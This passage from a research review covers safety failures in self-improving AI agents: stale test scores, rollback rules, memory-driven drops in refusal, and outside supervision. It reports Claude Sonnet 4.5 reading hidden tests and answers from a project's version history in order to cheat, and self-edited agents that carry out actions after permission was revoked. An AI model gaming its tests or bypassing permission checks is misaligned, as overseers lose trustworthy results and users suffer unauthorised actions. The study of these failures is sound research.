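During preliminary tests, Roesner and Kohno noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes cheating in Hyperagents. For each programming task, the system gave the agent a project folder without the correct solution or the hidden tests, but both were still in the project's version history, where the model found them with ordinary commands.

The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same fault. Roesner and Kohno fixed it in both systems before their main experiments, and the developers of Hyperagents confirmed the problem. Roesner and Kohno believe it also affected the published Polyglot experiments, although the older models used there may not have exploited it. This makes the Polyglot gains somewhat less certain.

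The leak also made contamination easier, because a poisoned benchmark's answer key contains the insecure solution. The agent could not edit the tests, but its access to the answers undermined them.

### Insecure tools without an attacker

Self-editing agents can also acquire insecure tools by accident. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) studied agents that wrote tools and reused them on later tasks. Agents running on leading models of the time created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. They also failed to identify and reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time.

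Accumulated experience can weaken other safeguards too. One coding agent in the study refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after it added strategies from earlier, ordinary software tasks to its memory. Nobody had rewarded the agent for accepting harmful requests.

Testing an agent on unseen tasks can expose shortcuts that work only on particular tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that such shortcuts produced the gains that disappeared in their own test. But testing on unseen tasks can miss shortcuts that work throughout a benchmark, like the stock answer in the multiple-choice maths questions. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives another example from a benchmark about US Treasury documents, where a statement of units such as "in millions" almost always comes just before a table, so an agent could learn to look for units only there.

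Zhu and colleagues therefore kept 21 unseen software tasks the same but changed the formatting of the problem descriptions and the order of the information that tools returned. The gain from an existing method for improving scaffolds fell from 8.57 to 3.81 percentage points. Their own method, which uses a second agent to look for such changes during editing, kept 10.48 of its 11.43 points. The comparison between the methods is uncertain with so few tasks, but the experiment shows that a gain on unseen tasks can depend on a benchmark's format.

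Changing the format wouldn't necessarily expose the certificate flaw, because code that skips the check can connect to any working server. A test could catch the flaw by including an impostor server with a bad certificate and giving credit only if the program refuses to connect.

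## Recovering after a bad self-edit

After a test exposes a flaw, the faulty version keeps running until something replaces it. The rules for replacing it can fail even when a correct version is available. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several such rules on programs that need permission to act.

### A stored permission that goes out of date

Suppose an agent reads documents for an office and must confirm before each one that it still has permission. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, a full permission check takes 12 units and a reading takes 1, so ten readings, each with a full check, take 130 units.

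An editor told to reduce the number of units used makes the agent store the result of its first check. The agent's permission token has a version number that changes whenever someone alters the token, and looking up this number takes 1 unit. The edited agent looks it up before each reading and repeats the full check only if the number has changed. The first reading takes 14 units and the other nine take 2 each, for a total of 32.

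This version passes every test. Then the office introduces delegated permissions, under which the agent may read a document only while its manager may. If someone revokes the manager's permission after the sixth reading, the agent loses its permission too, but the number on its token stays the same. The original version would refuse the last four readings, but this one carries them out.

In Moser and colleagues' example, where the score rises as the system gets worse, the benchmark was misleading from the start. Here the test results were correct when the system recorded them, but a change in the rules made them out of date.

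### Four decisions

In the experiments, a language model edited small programs that read records, wrote files, used tools or acted with a user's consent. It usually wrote two proposals per generation. It was instructed to reduce cost or tidy the code, and always to obey the permission rules. The test environment kept its own record of what each program did, so a program couldn't hide an unauthorised action. A fully correct program also had to complete all the permitted work, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything.

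Zhang and colleagues separate four decisions that a self-improving system may otherwise make with a single rule:

- which versions pass the tests
- which version runs
- which version the editor revises next
- what happens if no version passes

### Old scores that keep a faulty version running

One experiment followed 72 histories, each a series of versions descended from a correct program. After four generations, the researchers introduced a new permission rule like the one about the manager, along with tests for it. In 22 of the 24 histories that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, the current version was unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's versions tended to fail to do permitted work, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. All the original programs still worked.

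Systems that edited the current version and tested the results soon repaired the fault. Those that chose a version from an archive by its score did so only if they retested that version before running it.

| Scores used to choose the version to edit | Scores used to choose the version to run | Unsafe at the end, of 72 | Unsafe on independent tests, of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 | 23 |
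| Current | Old | 22 | 23 |
| Old | Current | 0 | 2 |
| Current | Current | 0 | 0 |

Retesting only the version to be edited did not change how many histories ended up unsafe. In 123 of the 132 cases where selection by the old scores picked an unsafe version, the editor had already written a proposal that passed the new tests.

The researchers then tried the same kind of change with parts of OpenEvolve, an open-source program that evolves code, and parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring they left unchanged. In 22 of 48 histories, the old scores kept the same unsafe program in use through all 100 rounds of editing, although every affected archive contained a correct program. The Darwin Gödel Machine's own experiments didn't have this problem because their tasks stayed the same.

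In one history, the editor wrote the faulty program in round 3. It scored 0.108 under the old rules and zero under the new ones. Correct programs appeared in rounds 9 and 13, but the system kept choosing the faulty one until the experiment ended. A correct program usually has to do more checking, which uses more resources, so it can easily rank below the faulty program's old score. When the researchers refreshed the scores, the system switched to the program from round 13 before the editor had written any new code.

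The next table compares histories that continued to round 60 with and without refreshed scores.

| Result, of 48 histories | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the original tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

The independent tests combined events in ways that the original tests hadn't. One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored separate decisions for separate requests, but only one version number for the token they shared. Suppose it has stored permission for requests A and B, and someone then revokes both. The next time request A is made, the program detects that the version number has changed, repeats the check for A and saves the new number. When request B is made, the saved number matches, so the program wrongly treats its old decision about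 B as current.

All 22 faulty programs in the OpenEvolve and Darwin Gödel Machine experiments came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it isn't necessarily the riskier editor in general. In another task, built on Casbin, a real permission-checking library, old scores preserved unsafe programs in 12 of 24 histories, and those programs came from Sonnet.

### When every proposal fails

Even a system with up-to-date tests needs a rule for which version to run when none passes. A common rule is to keep the current version whenever every proposal fails. This makes sense if the current version works, but if it has just failed the same tests, the rule keeps a known fault in operation.

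Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet the same 42 faulty programs to repair. Both of GPT's proposals failed in six cases, and both of Sonnet's failed in eight. The usual rule keeps the current program when every proposal fails, so the faulty program stayed in use in all 14 cases. A *fallback* to the original program made all 14 safe at once. This result follows almost directly from the two rules, but a longer experiment shows how much the choice can matter. Across 198 histories, an unsafe program was in use on 346 occasions after full testing began. Each time, the system had kept the previous generation's code because every proposal had failed. All but one of these occasions involved Qwen3 Coder, so a better editor makes the problem much rarer.

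The last version that passed its tests is an unreliable fallback. When the researchers introduced the new permission rules in the 72 histories, they also retested each history's latest version that had passed all the old tests. Only 37 of these versions were fully correct, and 20 were unsafe. *Validated rollback* therefore retests earlier versions under the current rules, runs one that passes, and pauses the program if none does.

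Pausing was useful when a further rule change made every stored program invalid, including the original. The editor found a repair in the first generation in 23 of 24 histories and in the second in the other. A system that kept its current version would have run an unsafe program in the meantime, while one that paused did nothing for a generation. Pausing is a good choice for a program that reads documents and for the pump agent, which can safely leave its pump off, but it would be a poor choice for a program that controls a ventilator.

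### Editing the original or the failed version

A system can run one version of a program while an editor revises another. Zhang and colleagues compared revising the faulty code with revising the original, using the same faulty programs, tests and information about the failure. Neither method automatically put the original program back into use. Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder each worked on faults they had made, while the other two editors worked on all 42 faults.

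| Editor | Unsafe after editing the faulty version | Unsafe after editing the original |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder | 14 of 42 | 1 of 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

Most of the difference in the first row came from Qwen3 Coder. Devstral repaired its programs either way, and GLM did only slightly better with the original.

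The starting point made more difference in a separate experiment that began with correct programs and let each editor make its own mistakes. These are the results for the user-consent tasks after 12 generations, with full testing from the fourth:

| Editor | Unsafe when editing the latest version | Unsafe when editing the original |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 | 17 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 7 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
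| Qwen3 Coder | 24 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

About as many histories became unsafe at some point when the system edited the original (63 of 72) as with the other method (61 of 72), but far fewer stayed unsafe when it edited the original.

This is probably because the original code doesn't contain the mistake, so an editor that starts from it doesn't have to find the mistake. One faulty consent program was missing a single comparison. It checked what the user had agreed to and whether the agreement had expired, but not whether anything had changed since. It asked the user once and carried out four requests, although the user had withdrawn consent after the second. The repaired version asked each time and refused the last two requests, which raised the cost from 16 units to 50.

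### What the safer rules cost

The main experiment compared the methods in 288 matched histories covering all four kinds of task. Savings are relative to the original program and don't account for testing.

| Method | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the latest version, with full testing from generation 4 | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original, with full testing from generation 4 | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
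| Block unauthorised actions as they happen | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full testing from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

Full testing and validated rollback kept more than two thirds of the least careful method's savings, some of which came from skipping necessary checks. Blocking actions as they happened prevented harm, but 35 of the programs still failed to do all their permitted work.

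Testing can use more resources than the optimisation saves if each version does little work. This happened when each version handled the standard workload only once. When each handled it 100 times, the total saving after accounting for tests was about 35% with validated rollback and 37% with full testing.

Half of the original programs also contained deliberately redundant checks, which made some of the savings easy. In the experiment with refreshed scores, the programs that passed the independent tests saved a median of only 16.9% compared with a program that made one full check per request.

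### What the experiments supply from outside

These methods rely on things the system doesn't have to produce or judge itself. The researchers supplied an original program known to be correct, a written statement of what was allowed, tests that matched that statement, and an independent record of every action. The editor was a fixed language model that changed another program, never its own code or its way of editing.

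An agent that works on open-ended tasks may have no correct original to return to. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent solved only 20% of its tasks, so going back to it would have undone most of the progress. Going back also restores any flaw the original had.

The tests matter even more, because the system received them together with the new permission rule, whereas in practice someone has to notice the change and work out what to test. Recomputing a score with the old tests would give the same wrong answer, much as general security tests failed to remove the certificate flaw from Roesner and Kohno's contaminated agents.

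The problem may also be less common outside these tasks. Zhang and colleagues had agents improve the notes and conversation history they used for airline and retail customer service. To test the agents, the researchers added a message in which the customer withdrew permission, followed by unrelated conversation, and asked for the agent's next action. After four unrelated exchanges, the agents proposed an unauthorised action in 42 of 224 cases before the editing and 40 afterwards. After 12 exchanges, the numbers were 21 and 17. The agents did forget withdrawn permissions, but editing themselves didn't make this worse.

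### Safety losses in other agents

Other studies have found that agents become less safe as they change themselves, even when nobody is trying to corrupt them. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by training its model on tasks chosen based on its recent failures. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the share of risky test tasks in which SEAgent completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Shao and colleagues found that SEAgent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before the training, but did neither afterwards.

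A self-edit can make an agent less safe without changing its weights. Shao and colleagues also tested AFlow, a program that rearranges the steps an agent goes through. It produced a harmless-looking design that generated three answers and combined them. With this design, the agent refused 5.6% of requests for harmful code, down from 36.3%, partly because the combining step favored detailed answers, and the most detailed answer was sometimes the most dangerous.

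*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports smaller losses in agents that stored experience from their tasks. After they did, attacks succeeded more often in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 17% to 23%.

A more capable agent may also do more harm simply because it gets further into a task. In *SEABench* (2026), a set of deliberately difficult tests, self-changing agents completed 47.2% of their tasks, while unchanged agents completed 35.7%. The self-changing agents also had more safety failures, with 1,105 in 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 in as many attempts for the unchanged agents. Some of the extra failures may have occurred at stages that the unchanged agents never reached.

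The speed of the decline affects how well rollback works. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a customer-service agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began giving refunds too freely. Restoring its memory from before that refund would probably have solved the problem. But when models trained on problems they had set themselves, their safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Each version may then be so close to the last that a gate comparing the two accepts every step. The gate should therefore also compare new versions with the first.

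Shao and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent log of changes and a tested way to return to a safe version. They tried simpler repairs, none of which restored the original level of safety. Memories had lowered the coding agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4%, and telling the agent to treat those memories as references raised the rate only to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to AFlow's combining step raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

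### Small amounts of outside supervision

Jiang considers it an open question whether a system can stay safe through repeated changes when no human input reaches its goals, feedback, updates or actions. Some evidence suggests that a little outside help makes a large difference, but the study with human help measured ability, not safety, and the study that measured safety used a model as the supervisor rather than a human.

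Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, studied R-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself questions and learns from answering them. Without help, the model's questions became less varied and then much longer, which made them harder without requiring deeper reasoning. The researchers then gave the model a small sample from a collection of 232,000 questions and answers, both to imitate and to train on. With 1% of the collection, about 2,300 examples, an eight-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 53.7 under R-Zero alone to 55.1. With 5%, it reached 56.7, and the length and variety of the questions stayed stable.

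*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a separate language model to comment on the tasks, reasoning and results during training, and added a summary of these comments to the learning model's instructions. One test measured how often a model avoided copying harmful shortcuts from its memory.

| Eight-billion-parameter model | Shortcuts resisted |
|---|---|
| Before self-training | 61.0% |
| After R-Zero | 34.1% |
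| After R-Zero with fixed safety instructions | 43.9% |
| After R-Zero with the supervisor | 73.2% |

The supervisor helped much less with a smaller coding model that was self-trained by another method. Self-training raised the success rate of attacks on that model from 15.6% to 24.1%, and the supervisor lowered it only to 22.5%.

Shi and colleagues found that reviewing a low to moderate share of the work gave nearly all the benefit, which would matter a lot if the reviewer were a person. Their supervisor was outside the system in that the learning model couldn't alter it. But it belonged to the same Qwen family as the models it supervised, so it may have missed some of the same mistakes.
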